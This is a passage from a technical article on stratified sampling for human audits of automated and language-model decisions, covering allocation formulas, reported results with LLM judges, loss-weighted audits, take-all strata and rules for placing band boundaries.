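The bound is tightest when $\sum_h W_h^2/n_h$ is smallest. Minimising this sum is the problem behind Neyman's rule with every $S_h$ equal, so the solution is proportional allocation. For 1,000 reviews of the invented population, the inequality guarantees with 95% probability an error below 4.3 points under proportional allocation and below 4.9 points under Neyman allocation. The usual margins of two standard errors favour Neyman allocation instead, at about 1.1 points compared with 1.3 under proportional allocation. Large errors were rarer in the simulations than the bound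 allows, so the guarantee is very cautious. An organisation that insists on it gives up the precision gained from Neyman allocation.

### Scores from automatic judges

Many audits depend on human judgement rather than an answer key. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured both gains on four datasets for which people had already judged every item. They hid the judgements, revealed only those for the items a sampling method selected, and compared the resulting estimate with the average over the whole dataset.

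In three of the datasets, people had compared two answers to the same request, and the aim was to estimate how often they preferred a designated one. Two language models, one from Mistral and one from Qwen, acted as automatic judges. Each gave probabilities that the designated answer would win, tie or lose, and the score was the win probability plus half the tie probability. Because such judges can favour whichever answer comes first, the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. The fourth dataset, AttributedQA, contains answers from 19 question-answering systems to the same 1,000 questions, with human verdicts on whether the cited evidence supports each answer. Its scores came from an automatic checker called AutoAIS. All these scores predict a human verdict rather than measure a model's confidence in its own decision, but they can be used to sort cases for review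 in the same way.

Liu and colleagues cut each dataset into ten bands of equal size by score. They did this within each natural group if a dataset had them, so HelpSteer3, with its four kinds of task, had 40 bands. They sampled a quarter of the items. The baseline used the same budget and natural groups but no score bands. To measure the allocation gain, they used the complete human judgements to find the best whole-number quotas, with at least two reviews per band. The table gives the reductions in mean squared error, which equals the variance because the estimates are unbiased. If a cell has two figures, the first is for the Mistral judge and the second for Qwen.

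| Dataset | Items | Cut from score bands | Further cut from the best quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 648 | 18%, 29% | 1–3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 2,870 | 7%, 14% | 1–3% |
| HelpSteer3 | 2,017 | 30%, 38% | 7.5%, 11.1% |
| AttributedQA (19 systems) | 1,000 each | 32–66% | 8–69% |

To check that the banding gain came from the information in the scores, the researchers shuffled the scores among the items and formed the bands again. Over 100 shuffles, the average error was within 0.2% of the baseline in every case.

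The gain also depends on the judge. On all three preference datasets, Qwen's scores produced a larger banding gain than Mistral's, even though the items and the human judgements were the same. For HelpSteer3 with Qwen, the gain hardly depended on the budget. It was 38% when people reviewed a quarter of the items and 36% when they reviewed 5%.

For that same combination, optimal quotas could have removed at most another 11.09% of the error. The large sample makes this figure higher than it would be in most audits. When people review a quarter of a dataset, the finite-population correction reduces the variance of proportional allocation by a quarter but doesn't change the amount saved by reallocating. In an audit of 1% of a much larger population with the same bands, the reduction would be about 8%. Proportional allocation would then need roughly 1,090 reviews to match the precision of 1,000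 reviews under optimal quotas.

The allocation gain can be much larger, as on AttributedQA. For one system, RTR-2, the human verdicts did not vary within any of the five lowest-scoring bands. Those bands held half the answers, so they received half the reviews under proportional allocation, and the auditors learned nothing from the reviews after the first in each band. Moving those later reviews to the other five bands would nearly double the number of useful reviews. On AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena there was much less to gain, because human preferences varied by similar amounts in most bands. Liu and colleagues recommend that a team with no relevant earlier judgements start with proportional sampling within score bands, since quotas based on guesses can increase the error.

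These results probably understate what allocation could do for a typical automated process. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 19% of the exam questions, and people found the evidence inadequate for 29% of the best AttributedQA system's answers. Few organisations would let a model decide insurance claims at those error rates. The calculation for rare errors suggests that allocation's share of the combined gain grows as models improve, although none of these experiments tests this at an error rate of 1% or 2%.

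### An 85% saving without Neyman allocation

*Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, European Conference on Information Retrieval, 2026) reports that banding can reduce the number of human judgements by up to 85% compared with simple random sampling. In the study, language models graded how relevant documents were to search queries, using three or four grades. The audit estimated the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's grade and a person's. People kept reviewing grades until the estimated margin of error, at 95% confidence, fell to 0.05.

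The researchers formed bands from the model's grade, either alone or combined with the probability the model assigned to that grade. The table shows the average number of human judgements over ten simulated audits, using the number of bands that worked best in each case. Choosing that number after seeing the results makes the banded methods look somewhat better than they are.

| Collection | Model | Simple random | Bands by grade | Bands by grade and probability |
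|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust 2004 | Mistral 7B | 451 | 335 | 273 |
| Robust 2004 | Llama 8B | 1,045 | 246 | 187 |
| Robust 2004 | Qwen 30B | 824 | 257 | 115 |
| Deep Learning 2019 | Mistral 7B | 1,016 | 794 | 787 |
| Deep Learning 2019 | Llama 8B | 1,420 | 1,008 | 940 |
| Deep Learning 2019 | Qwen 30B | 1,152 | 855 | 818 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | Mistral 7B | 1,171 | 639 | 631 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | Llama 8B | 1,534 | 748 | 672 |
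| Deep Learning 2020 | Qwen 30B | 1,175 | 642 | 576 |

None of the headline saving for Qwen on Robust 2004, from 824 judgements to 115, comes from Neyman allocation. At each step, the procedure picks a band with probability equal to its weight and then picks a judgement at random within that band. Every judgement in the population therefore has practically the same chance of selection, as in a simple random sample.

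The saving must then come from the weighted estimate, whose margin of error includes only the variation within bands. An organisation can get most of the gain from banding even if it draws its sample without bands, by weighting the sample by band afterwards, which statisticians call *post-stratification*. In the invented population, a post-stratified simple random sample of 1,000 has only about 1.2% more variance than a proportional one.

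Most of the reduction also comes from the assigned grade, with a smaller part from confidence. For Qwen on Robust 2004, banding by grade alone reduces the count from 824 to 257, or by 69%. Merlo and colleagues tested how well each feature predicted whether a grade was correct, and the grade was a better predictor than the model's probability for every model and collection. These models make mistakes much more often with some grades than with others. An organisation auditing claim decisions might likewise find that approvals and refusals have different error rates at the same confidence score.

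The final drop from 257 to 115 needs more caution. Reviewing stops as soon as the estimated margin is small enough, and that estimate depends on the verdicts so far. If the first few reviews in a small band happen to agree, the band's estimated variance is zero, and the audit can stop too early. Splitting the population into more bands makes this more likely. This procedure violates Kadane's condition that the decision to stop must not depend on the results. The average estimates were close to the true values, but ten simulated audits per setting are too few to show whether the 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time.

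The saving also depends on what is being estimated. Merlo and colleagues repeated the exercise for Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for matches expected by chance. Kappa is not a simple average, so it needs a special estimator, and the one they used works only with bands based on assigned grade. On the two Deep Learning collections, using one band per grade saved between 2% and 20% of the judgements. On Robust 2004, the banded audits needed more judgements than simple random sampling. For Llama, they needed at least 1,279 instead of 956, although the same kind of bands had saved 76% for that model when estimating the mean absolute error.

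Merlo and colleagues attribute the reversal to the uneven sizes of the bands. On Robust 2004, more than 85% of the documents fell in the band for irrelevant ones, but the kappa estimator needs a fair number of judgements from every band. Sampling in proportion to size is slow to collect enough from the small bands. Sampling more heavily from those bands might have helped, but the experiment used only proportional sampling.

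## How does the best allocation change with the cost of errors and the purpose of the audit?

Neyman allocation is best only for estimating the overall error rate when every review costs the same. An organisation may instead want to know how much its mistakes cost, how often the model is wrong in each band, or which of two models to use. One formula gives the best allocation for most of these purposes.

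Suppose that the uncertainty an audit should reduce has the form $\sum_h a_h/n_h$, where $a_h$ depends on the purpose, and that a review in band $h$ costs $c_h$. With $C$ to spend in total, the best allocation is

$$n_h = C\,\frac{\sqrt{a_h/c_h}}{\sum_k\sqrt{a_kc_k}}.$$

The derivation is the same as for Neyman's rule, with $\lambda c_h$ in place of $\lambda$. Neyman allocation is the special case where $a_h=W_h^2S_h^2$ and costs are equal. Because of the square roots, a band with four times the $a_h$ of another gets twice as many reviews, and a band whose reviews cost four times as much gets half as many.

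The standard errors below leave out the finite-population correction, except for groups of cases that people review in full.

### The total cost of errors

To estimate the loss from errors, the auditor records each reviewed decision's loss, which is zero if the decision is right, instead of a 0 or 1. The formula then uses the standard deviation of the loss per case, so if every error in band $h$ has loss $\ell_h$, $S_h$ becomes $\ell_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$.

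Suppose an insurer lets its model pay large claims only when the model is very confident, so an error in the invented population costs $1,000 in the top band and $100 in any other band.

| Confidence score | Loss per error | Total loss | Reviews for the error rate | Reviews for the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and over | $1,000 | $600,000 | 347 | 842 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | $100 | $80,000 | 228 | 55 |
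| 0.90 to 0.95 | $100 | $100,000 | 174 | 42 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | $100 | $120,000 | 140 | 34 |
| under 0.80 | $100 | $140,000 | 111 | 27 |
| All | | $1,040,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The new allocation estimates the total loss with a standard error of $224,000, compared with $323,000 for the allocation designed for the error rate. The older allocation would need about 2,080 reviews to match that precision. But the new allocation estimates the error rate less precisely than a simple random sample does, with a standard error of 0.92 percentage points compared with 0.69.

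Even $224,000 is more than a fifth of the total. The top band accounts for most of the loss, and 842 reviews there find only about eight mistakes on average.

The loss from an error can be measured in something other than money. In *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring*, Sadinle and colleagues at Amazon estimate the fraction of customer attention that goes to products with a defect in their listing, so a wrong description on a popular page matters more than the same mistake on a page nobody visits. Each product's weight, such as its number of page visits, serves as the loss, and the company knows it for every product before any audit.

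### Losses that vary within a band

Claims in the same band can differ greatly in size, which also raises $S_h$. In *Sample Design for Audit Populations*, Norris (2018) calculates this increase for audits of MediCal, California's version of the public health insurance programme Medicaid. The auditors know how much a clinic or pharmacy claimed for each visit or prescription, but they must check the documents to learn how much to disallow. They extrapolate the disallowed total from the sample to all the claims, and the provider has to repay that amount or a related one.

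Suppose that an error always invalidates the whole claim and is equally likely for small and large claims. Let $m_h$ be the average claim in band $h$ and $v_h$ the standard deviation of the claims divided by that average. For a large band, Norris's formula for the variance of the loss per claim can be written as

$$S_h^2=m_h^2\big(p_h(1-p_h)+p_hv_h^2\big).$$

If all claims are the same size, $v_h$ is zero and only the first term remains. If $v_h=2$, which is realistic for skewed amounts, $S_h$ more than doubles in every band of the invented population.

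Variation in claim sizes changes the allocation very little when all the bands have the same mix of sizes. No band's quota moves by more than 16 reviews out of 1,000. However, the audit needs about five and a half times as many reviews to estimate the total loss with the same relative precision. The allocation changes more when only some bands have widely varying claims. If $v_h$ is 2 in the top band and zero elsewhere, with the same average claim everywhere, the top band's quota rises from 347 to 544.

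Varying amounts also change which error rates are hardest to audit. For right-or-wrong verdicts, $S_h$ is largest at an error rate of 50%. For losses, the peak moves up as $v_h$ grows, and once $v_h$ reaches 1 the variance keeps rising up to an error rate of 100%. Norris calculated a peak of 67% for a simulated population of 9,000 home health claims and 100% for a more skewed one of 4,033 items, both modelled on published audit data. An auditor who has no estimate of the error rate can plan for the peak and be sure that the sample is large enough, although it may be much larger than necessary.

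The usual margin of two standard errors is less reliable for losses than for error rates. Most reviewed claims have no loss and a few have a large one, so the estimates may be far from normally distributed. Norris recommends simulating the planned audit under a range of error rates to check that its intervals would contain the true total as often as they should.

### Cases too large to leave to chance

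A few very large claims can dominate the uncertainty. Suppose the top band of the invented population contains 100 claims of $20,000 each, one of which is wrong, and every other error costs $100. The true total loss is about $520,000. An audit using the allocation for the error rate has less than a 1% chance of reviewing the $20,000 error. If the audit includes it, that one case represents about 173 others and adds nearly $3.5 million to the estimate. The standard error is $269,000.

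The insurer can avoid this by putting the 100 large claims in a band of their own. The formula gives this band a quota of 104, more than its size, so people should review every claim in it, and the band then adds nothing to the variance. Dividing the other 900 reviews among the remaining cases lowers the standard error to $57,000. In the earlier examples, a band's quota exceeded its size only when people reviewed over a third of all decisions. Here it happens in an audit of 1%, because the losses in this band vary about a hundred times as much as the average.

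Business surveys have long dealt with the largest firms in this way. The survey literature calls such a group a take-all or certainty stratum. Hedlin, in *Minimum Variance Stratification of a Finite Population*, gives a condition for where it should begin. Let $\bar x$ and $S$ be the mean and standard deviation in the highest group that is still sampled, and $f$ the share of that group in the sample. The best cut-off is

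$$b=\bar x+\frac{S}{\sqrt f}.$$

At a review rate of 4%, the cut-off is five standard deviations above the mean, and at 1% it is ten. The formula comes from balancing two effects. Reviewing one more large case for certain reduces the sampled group's variation by the square of that case's distance from the mean, but leaves one fewer review for the rest of the group.

Hedlin's condition assumes that the audit measures the same amount used for sorting. In a claims audit that is rarely true, since the loss on most claims is zero. If errors are rare, invalidate the whole claim, and are equally likely at every claim size, the same balancing argument puts the cut-off at $\sqrt{E[x^2]/f}$, where $E[x^2]$ is the average squared claim in the sampled group. The error rate cancels out, so the insurer can calculate the cut-off from its claims records alone.

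### Reviews that take longer

Cases where a model has low confidence may take people longer to check. If time is the main constraint, $c_h$ is the average time per review, and the review rate in each band should be proportional to $S_h/\sqrt{c_h}$.

Suppose that a review takes 20 minutes in the lowest band of the invented population and 5 minutes elsewhere. Neyman's original allocation of 1,000 reviews would take about 111 hours. The best use of the same time is 416, 273, 209, 167 and 67 reviews, from the top band down, for a total of 1,132. The lowest band's review rate halves relative to the other bands, but it only falls from 2.8% to 1.7% because the time saved is shared among all the bands, including the lowest.

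Adjusting for the difference in review time lowers the standard error only from 0.54 to 0.52 points here, because the slow band is small. The adjustment helps more when slow and fast cases each make up a large part of the work.

The same square-root rule applies when one kind of checking is far cheaper than another. Choi and colleagues consider an audit in which a second language model judges many answers, and people review a smaller set to measure how often that model is wrong. The best ratio of human reviews to automatic verdicts varies inversely with the square root of the cost of a human review relative to an automatic verdict. If human reviews become 100 times as expensive and nothing else changes, the ratio should fall by a factor of ten.

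Cheap verdicts from a model judge may not make an audit cheaper, because people still have to measure the judge's errors. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model with a judge on MMLU-Pro. Even with free verdicts, the judge would have reduced the number of human reviews in only six of them, compared with a simple random sample. At October 2026 prices, the best of the six, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B's answers, would save money if a human review cost more than about $0.09, and the worst would if it cost more than $21.55. No pairing saved human reviews on MMMU-Pro. These comparisons leave out the cost of finding enough right and wrong answers to test the judge on. A banded audit would also be harder to beat than a simple random sample.

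### An error rate for each band

An organisation deciding which bands to automate needs an error rate for each one. The best allocation depends on whether the organisation measures precision in percentage points or relative to each band's error rate.

To estimate every band's error rate with equal precision in percentage points, the audit needs the same variance $p_h(1-p_h)/n_h$ in every band, so $n_h$ must be proportional to $p_h(1-p_h)$. In the invented population, this divides 1,000 reviews into 19, 73, 171, 304 and 433, and each band's estimated error rate has a standard error of about 2.3 points. No other division of the 1,000 reviews gives a smaller maximum standard error.

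That precision is nearly useless for the top band, where the true error rate is 1% and 19 reviews have about an 83% chance of finding no mistakes. The allocation also raises the standard error of the overall error rate to almost 1.5 percentage points, because it assigns so few reviews to the band that holds 60% of the decisions.

The number of reviews required depends heavily on what the organisation already knows about the error rate. Tripathi, Jagannathan and Dhamodharaswamy calculate in *Estimating Precisions for Multiple Binary Classifiers Under Limited Samples* that estimating a rate to within 3 points with 95% confidence takes 1,068 reviews if the rate could be anything, but only 385 if the organisation knows that at least 90% of the cases are right. Achieving the same margin in each of the invented population's five bands would take 5,340 reviews in total if the rates could be anything,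 and about 2,250 if the true error rates were known.

Equal relative precision means that each band's standard error is the same fraction of its error rate. The square of that fraction is $(1-p_h)/(p_hn_h)$, so $n_h$ must be proportional to $(1-p_h)/p_h$. This gives quotas of 718, 174, 65, 29 and 14, nearly the reverse of those for equal precision in points. Relative precision depends mainly on how many mistakes the reviewers find, so the top band, where mistakes are rarest, needs the largest quota. With these quotas, reviewers can expect to find five to seven mistakes in each band.

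With so few mistakes, the standard error is about 37% of the error rate. The estimate would typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points in the top band and 13 in the lowest. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the error rate in every band would take nearly 13,800 reviews, 9,900 of them in the top band. An organisation that needs to tell a 1% error rate from a 2% one could use that precision, but one that only needs to know whether a band's error rate is under 5% needs far fewer reviews.

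### A guarantee that assumes no error rates

All the allocations so far depend on error rates that the audit is meant to estimate. Hoeffding's bound depends instead on how far a single verdict can move the estimate, which is why Choi and colleagues favour proportional allocation for it.

In the weighted estimate, each reviewed case in band $h$ adds either zero or $W_h/n_h$. One verdict can therefore move the estimate by at most $W_h/n_h$. Hoeffding's bound depends on the sum of the squares of these maximum effects. The $n_h$ cases in band $h$ contribute

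$$n_h\left(\frac{W_h}{n_h}\right)^2=\frac{W_h^2}{n_h}.$$

So $a_h=W_h^2$, and the general formula gives $n_h=nW_h$, which is proportional allocation. Each verdict then has a maximum effect of $1/n$ on the estimate. Any other allocation gives some verdicts more influence than others, and we can't tell whether those verdicts will be predictable without knowing the error rates.

With proportional allocation, the bound on the chance that the estimate is off by at least $\varepsilon$ becomes $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This is the same bound as for a simple random sample, and it does not depend on the band weights or error rates. Banding may make the estimate more precise, but it does not lower this bound.

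Guaranteeing an error below 1 point with 95% probability takes about 18,400 reviews, compared with about 1,650 for a margin of two standard errors in the invented population.

If the guarantee concerns money, the best quotas are proportional to $W_h\ell_h$, not $W_h$ alone, where $\ell_h$ is the largest possible loss in the band. One verdict can move the estimate by $W_h\ell_h/n_h$, so bands with larger possible losses need more reviews for their size. In the example with $1,000 errors in the top band, that band would get 938 of the 1,000 reviews.

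### Choosing the best of several systems

An audit may only need to establish which system is best. A precise estimate for each system helps, but the choice depends on the differences between the estimates. For systems $j$ and $k$, the variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_j-\hat p_k)=\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_j)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_k)-2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat p_j,\hat p_k).$$

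The covariance is positive when both estimates tend to be too high or too low together, for example because people reviewed both systems on the same unusually hard questions. These shared errors partly cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. Changing the allocation can reduce the overlap between the questions reviewed for each system, so that less of the error cancels.

Liu and colleagues tested this on AttributedQA, where 19 systems answered the same 1,000 questions. They compared proportional allocation with *score-based allocation*, which is Neyman allocation using standard deviations estimated from the automatic scores in place of the true ones. In each simulated audit, they shuffled the questions once and used the same order for every system so that the samples would overlap. For each system, they went down the list and took the first questions that fell in each of its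 bands until they had filled that band's quota.

With 250 human judgements per system, score-based allocation gave a lower mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems. But it identified the best system in 97.21% of the simulated audits, compared with 99.07% for proportional allocation.

| Judgements per system | Wrong winner, proportional | Wrong winner, score-based |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.10% | 14.21% |
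| 250 | 0.93% | 2.79% |
| 350 | 0.16% | 0.74% |

Score-based allocation also misordered slightly more pairs of systems at 250 judgements, 6.85% compared with 6.68%. Averaged over all pairs, lower covariance accounted for about 80% of the increase in the variance of the differences. Between the winner and its two closest rivals, most of the increase came from the variances of the individual estimates. The number of systems whose estimates improved doesn't show this, because lost precision does the most harm for systems near the top.

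Sharing questions between systems doesn't fully explain the result either. When Liu and colleagues drew the questions independently for each system, score-based allocation ordered pairs of systems slightly better on average than proportional allocation, but was still worse at finding the best system. An organisation choosing between systems should therefore test how well an allocation finds the best one. The experiment covers one set of systems and one automatic checker, so it doesn't show that proportional allocation is always better at this.

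An audit that compares the error rates of two models making the same yes-or-no decision on the same cases can use a simpler method. It should review only the cases where the models disagree, because where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, and the difference between their error rates is unaffected. If the models disagree on 5,000 of 100,000 decisions, reviewing 1,000 of those disagreements estimates the difference with a standard error of at most 0.16 percentage points. Separate simple random samples of 500 decisions from each model would give a standard error of about 1.4 points if both were wrong 5% of the time. However, the sample of disagreements can't be used to estimate either model's own error rate.

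### Several purposes at once

Most organisations want more than one answer from an audit. For each allocation of 1,000 reviews, the table shows the standard error, in percentage points, of the overall error rate and of the error rate in the least precisely estimated band.

| Purpose of the allocation | Reviews, top band to lowest | Overall rate | Least precise band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 347, 228, 174, 140, 111 | 0.54 | 4.5 |
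| Total loss, top-band errors ten times as costly | 842, 55, 42, 34, 27 | 0.92 | 9.2 |
| Band rates, equal precision in points | 19, 73, 171, 304, 433 | 1.47 | 2.3 |
| Band rates, equal relative precision | 718, 174, 65, 29, 14 | 0.86 | 13 |
| Hoeffding guarantee | 600, 200, 100, 60, 40 | 0.64 | 7.5 |
| Overall rate, with a limit of 3 points per band | 264, 173, 132, 178, 253 | 0.58 | 3.0 |

The last row, the earlier example with minimum quotas, is a good compromise between the overall rate and the band rates.

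An organisation that can't accept any loss of overall precision can enlarge the audit instead. Choudhry, Rao and Hidiroglou (2012), in *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation*, look for the smallest total sample that keeps the relative standard errors for each group and the whole population within set limits. The same approach works with limits in percentage points. In the invented population, a standard error of 0.5 points for the overall rate takes about 1,183 reviews under Neyman allocation. Adding the limit of 3 points per band raises that to about 1,250. The increase is small because the extra reviews in the two lowest bands also make the overall estimate slightly more precise, so the larger bands need fewer reviews.

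Limits treat a requirement as either met or not met. Statistical agencies that need both regional and national figures sometimes use priorities instead. Molefe and Clark, in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, describe a scheme in which each region's variance counts in proportion to its population raised to a power $q$ between 0 and 2, while a number $G$ sets the importance of the national figure. For the weighted estimates used here, a simple version has $a_h=(W_h^q+GW_h^2)S_h^2$, so that

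$$n_h\propto S_h\sqrt{W_h^q+GW_h^2}.$$

A large $G$ or $q=2$ gives Neyman allocation. With $q=1$ and $G=0$, the quotas in the invented population are 170, 194, 209, 216 and 211, close to an equal split. The overall standard error is 0.61 points, and no band has a standard error above 3.3 points. The minimum quotas in the table give a smaller overall standard error and a smaller maximum across bands, but priorities are useful when nobody can say exactly how precise each band's rate must be.

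Molefe and Clark study estimates that borrow information from other regions, for which the exact solution can produce zero or even negative sample sizes. As a simpler alternative, they suggest making each region's sample proportional to its population raised to some power, and choosing the power numerically. Under certain conditions this is almost as efficient as the optimum. In the invented population, a power of 0.4 gives 348, 225, 170, 139 and 118 reviews, which is very close to Neyman allocation. The rule works here because the smaller bands have higher error rates, and choosing the right power still requires some idea of those rates.

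Reusing reviews can also reduce the number needed when an audit serves several purposes. Tripathi and colleagues estimate the precision of several classifiers whose flagged items overlap. They take a reviewed sample from one classifier, keep the items that another classifier also flagged, and add new items that only the second one flagged. They must add enough new items to match the true proportions of shared and unshared items, or the shared ones would count too heavily. In their simulations, this reduced the sample needed for the second classifier by 33% on average.

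When two purposes call for very different allocations, averaging the two is a safe choice. The average of the quotas for the error rate and for the total loss is about 595, 142, 108, 87 and 69 across the five bands. With 1,000 reviews, it gives a standard error of 0.61 points for the error rate and $251,000 for the total loss, each about 12% above the best possible. Every band keeps at least half of its best quota for each purpose, so the variance can at most double and either standard error can rise by at most 41%.

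## Where should the band boundaries go, and how many bands are needed?

The allocations so far took the bands as given. The edges in the invented population, at confidence scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, are just round numbers. The weighted estimate is unbiased wherever an organisation puts its edges, provided it fixes them before seeing any verdicts, but badly placed edges waste reviews.

Survey statisticians have studied where to place band boundaries since 1950, mostly for populations such as businesses and farms. Their best-known rule assumes that the sorting variable is almost the same as the quantity being measured. A confidence score is very different from an audit verdict, so an audit needs a different rule.

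### Equal steps of the cumulative square root

Under Neyman allocation the variance is $(\sum_h W_hS_h)^2/n$, so the best edges make $\sum_h W_hS_h$ as small as possible. In 1950 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius worked out what this requires. Let $b$ be the edge between two neighbouring bands with means $\mu_h$ and $\mu_{h+1}$. A case exactly at the edge must add the same amount to the sum whichever band it joins, which gives

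$$\frac{S_h^2+(b-\mu_h)^2}{S_h}=\frac{S_{h+1}^2+(b-\mu_{h+1})^2}{S_{h+1}}.$$

This equation is hard to solve because the means and standard deviations depend on the edges it is supposed to find. A solution may also not be the best one. Hedlin (1998) notes in *On the Stratification of Highly Skewed Populations* that it can be a minimum, a maximum or neither.

Dalenius and Joseph Hodges published a shortcut for placing the boundaries in 1959, and *Stratification of Skewed Populations* (Gunning, 2006) sets it out step by step. The analyst divides the range of the sorting variable into many narrow classes, usually of equal width, then takes the square root of the number of cases in each class and keeps a running total. The band boundaries go where the running total comes closest to equal steps.

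*The construction of stratified designs in R with the package stratification* (Baillargeon and Rivest, 2011) applies the rule to 13,435 banks, sorted by the percentage of their lending that goes to industry. It uses 20 classes to form three bands.

| Industrial share of loans | Banks | Square root | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 5.35% | 3,464 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| 5.35% to 10.2% | 2,516 | 50.2 | 109.0 |
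| 10.2% to 15.05% | 2,157 | 46.4 | 155.5 |
| 15.05% to 19.9% | 1,581 | 39.8 | 195.2 |
| 19.9% to 24.75% | 1,142 | 33.8 | 229.0 |
| 24.75% to 29.6% | 746 | 27.3 | 256.3 |
| 29.6% to 34.45% | 512 | 22.6 | 279.0 |
| 13 more classes | 1,317 | 110.5 | 389.5 |

A third of 389.5 is 129.8, and two thirds is 259.6. The nearest running totals are 109.0 and 256.3, so the band boundaries go at 10.2% and 29.6%. To estimate the average industrial share with a standard error of 5% of that average, Neyman allocation with these bands needs a sample of 50 banks, with 14, 20 and 16 from the three bands. A simple random sample would need about 350.

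The square root comes from treating the cases as evenly spread within each band. A band of width $d_h$, where the density of cases is $f_h$, then has weight $W_h=f_hd_h$ and standard deviation $S_h=d_h/\sqrt{12}$, so

$$W_hS_h=\frac{\big(\sqrt{f_h}\,d_h\big)^2}{\sqrt{12}}.$$

Wherever the edges go, the values of $\sqrt{f_h}\,d_h$ add up to roughly the area under the curve $\sqrt f$. When numbers have a fixed total, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal, which is why the steps are equal. Equal steps also make $W_hS_h$ equal across bands, so Neyman allocation gives every band about the same sample size, as it nearly does for the banks.

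### Why verdicts need a different rule

The saving for the banks is so large because the sorting variable is also the quantity being measured. Hedlin calls that assumption unrealistic even for business surveys, and Baillargeon and Rivest say the same about using it to calculate sample sizes. It's still a fair approximation when, for example, last year's turnover closely predicts this year's.

The formula above does not work for verdicts. If every decision in a band has exactly a 10% chance of being wrong, the band has no width, so the formula gives a standard deviation of zero. The actual standard deviation is about 0.3, because one decision in ten is wrong and the score can't be used to tell which. Narrowing the bands removes only the variation due to differences in error probability, which is the smaller part in most audits.

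So the edges should depend on each decision's error probability, $p$. An organisation doesn't know these probabilities, but it can estimate them from the scores or from earlier audits. Suppose for now that it knows them.

Under proportional allocation, the variance is $\sum_h W_hp_h(1-p_h)/n$. Within any band,

$$p_h(1-p_h)=\text{average of }p(1-p)\;+\;\text{variance of }p.$$

Averaged over all the decisions, the first term is the same for every set of edges, so the best edges minimise the variance of $p$ within bands. *K-means clustering*, a standard method, uses the same criterion. It divides items into $k$ groups to minimise the items' squared distances from their group's average. Fogliato and colleagues prove this result and recommend running k-means on a prediction of whether each answer is right. In their tests on image classifiers, bands based on such predictions generally gave more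 precise estimates than bands made by clustering the images. Predictions from a second, more accurate model did better still.

A k-means edge lies halfway between the error rates of the bands on either side. Under Neyman allocation the edge is lower. Averaging Dalenius's condition over the two possible verdicts, and writing $p^*$ for the error probability at the edge, gives

$$\frac{p_h+p^*(1-2p_h)}{S_h}=\frac{p_{h+1}+p^*(1-2p_{h+1})}{S_{h+1}},$$

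which simplifies to

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\sqrt{\frac{p_h}{1-p_h}\cdot\frac{p_{h+1}}{1-p_{h+1}}}.$$

The odds of an error at the Neyman edge are the geometric mean of the odds in the two bands. When errors are rare, $p^*$ is close to $\sqrt{p_hp_{h+1}}$. Between bands with error rates of 1% and 16%, the Neyman edge is at about 4% and the k-means edge is at 8.5%.

The difference shows up in the invented population even with two bands. Proportional allocation does best with a split at a score of 0.90, which cuts the variance by 10% compared with simple random sampling. Neyman allocation does best with a split at 0.95, which cuts it by 30%. Neyman allocation with the k-means edge at 0.90 would cut it by 25%.

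Ordinary k-means software can also miss the best split by its own criterion. It starts from a guess and keeps moving cases to the group with the nearest average until nothing changes. If it starts with a split at 0.95, the two groups have error rates of 1.75% and 18%. Decisions scored from 0.90 to 0.95 have a 10% error rate, which is slightly closer to 18%, so they stay in the group below 0.95 and the program stops, even though a split at 0.90 is better. With a single sorting variable and a few possible boundaries, checking every option is easy.

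### Where the edges crowd together

With many narrow bands, the condition for the best edges turns into a formula for how closely to space them. Let $f(p)$ be the density of decisions with error probability $p$, and let $g(p)=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If every error probability had a band of its own, $\sum_h W_hS_h$ would equal the average of $g(p)$ over all decisions, and no set of edges can beat that. A band of width $d_h$ exceeds its share of this minimum because $g$ is curved. The excess is approximately

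$$W_h\cdot\frac{|g''(p)|}{2}\cdot\frac{d_h^2}{12}=\frac{f(p)\,d_h^3}{96\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}},$$

since $W_h\approx f(p)\,d_h$, the variance of $p$ within the band is about $d_h^2/12$, and $|g''(p)|=\tfrac14[p(1-p)]^{-3/2}$. Apart from a constant, the right side is the cube of

$$\frac{f(p)^{1/3}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,d_h .$$

These quantities again have a roughly fixed total, and the sum of their cubes is smallest when they are equal. The number of edges per unit of $p$ should therefore be proportional to $f(p)^{1/3}/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

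Band edges should be closer together where errors are rare. If decisions were equally common at error probabilities of 1% and 25%, edges would be more than four times as close together near 1%. In practice, accurate models also make many more decisions near 1%, so the edges there should be even closer. This effect grows only with the cube root of the density of decisions, so eight times the density justifies twice as many edges.

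Singh and Sukhatme published a more general rule in 1969. They considered a sorting variable $x$ that predicts the measured quantity with mean $m(x)$ and leaves a variance $v(x)$ unexplained. Their rule takes equal steps of the cumulative cube root of

$$f(x)\,\frac{v'(x)^2+4\,v(x)\,m'(x)^2}{v(x)^{3/2}}.$$

For verdicts sorted by error probability, $m=p$ and $v=p(1-p)$. The numerator of the fraction is then $(1-2p)^2+4p(1-p)=1$, so the cube root is the same expression as above. If the prediction is a straight line and the unexplained variance is constant, only $f(x)^{1/3}$ matters. This simpler version is usually called the cube-root rule.

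The root changes because of the unexplained variance. If the sorting variable explains all the variance, a band's standard deviation shrinks in proportion to its width, so $W_hS_h$ has a factor of $d_h^2$. If some variance always remains, narrowing the band can reduce only the part of $W_hS_h$ above what the remaining variance contributes, and that part has a factor of $d_h^3$.

### Five ways of placing three edges

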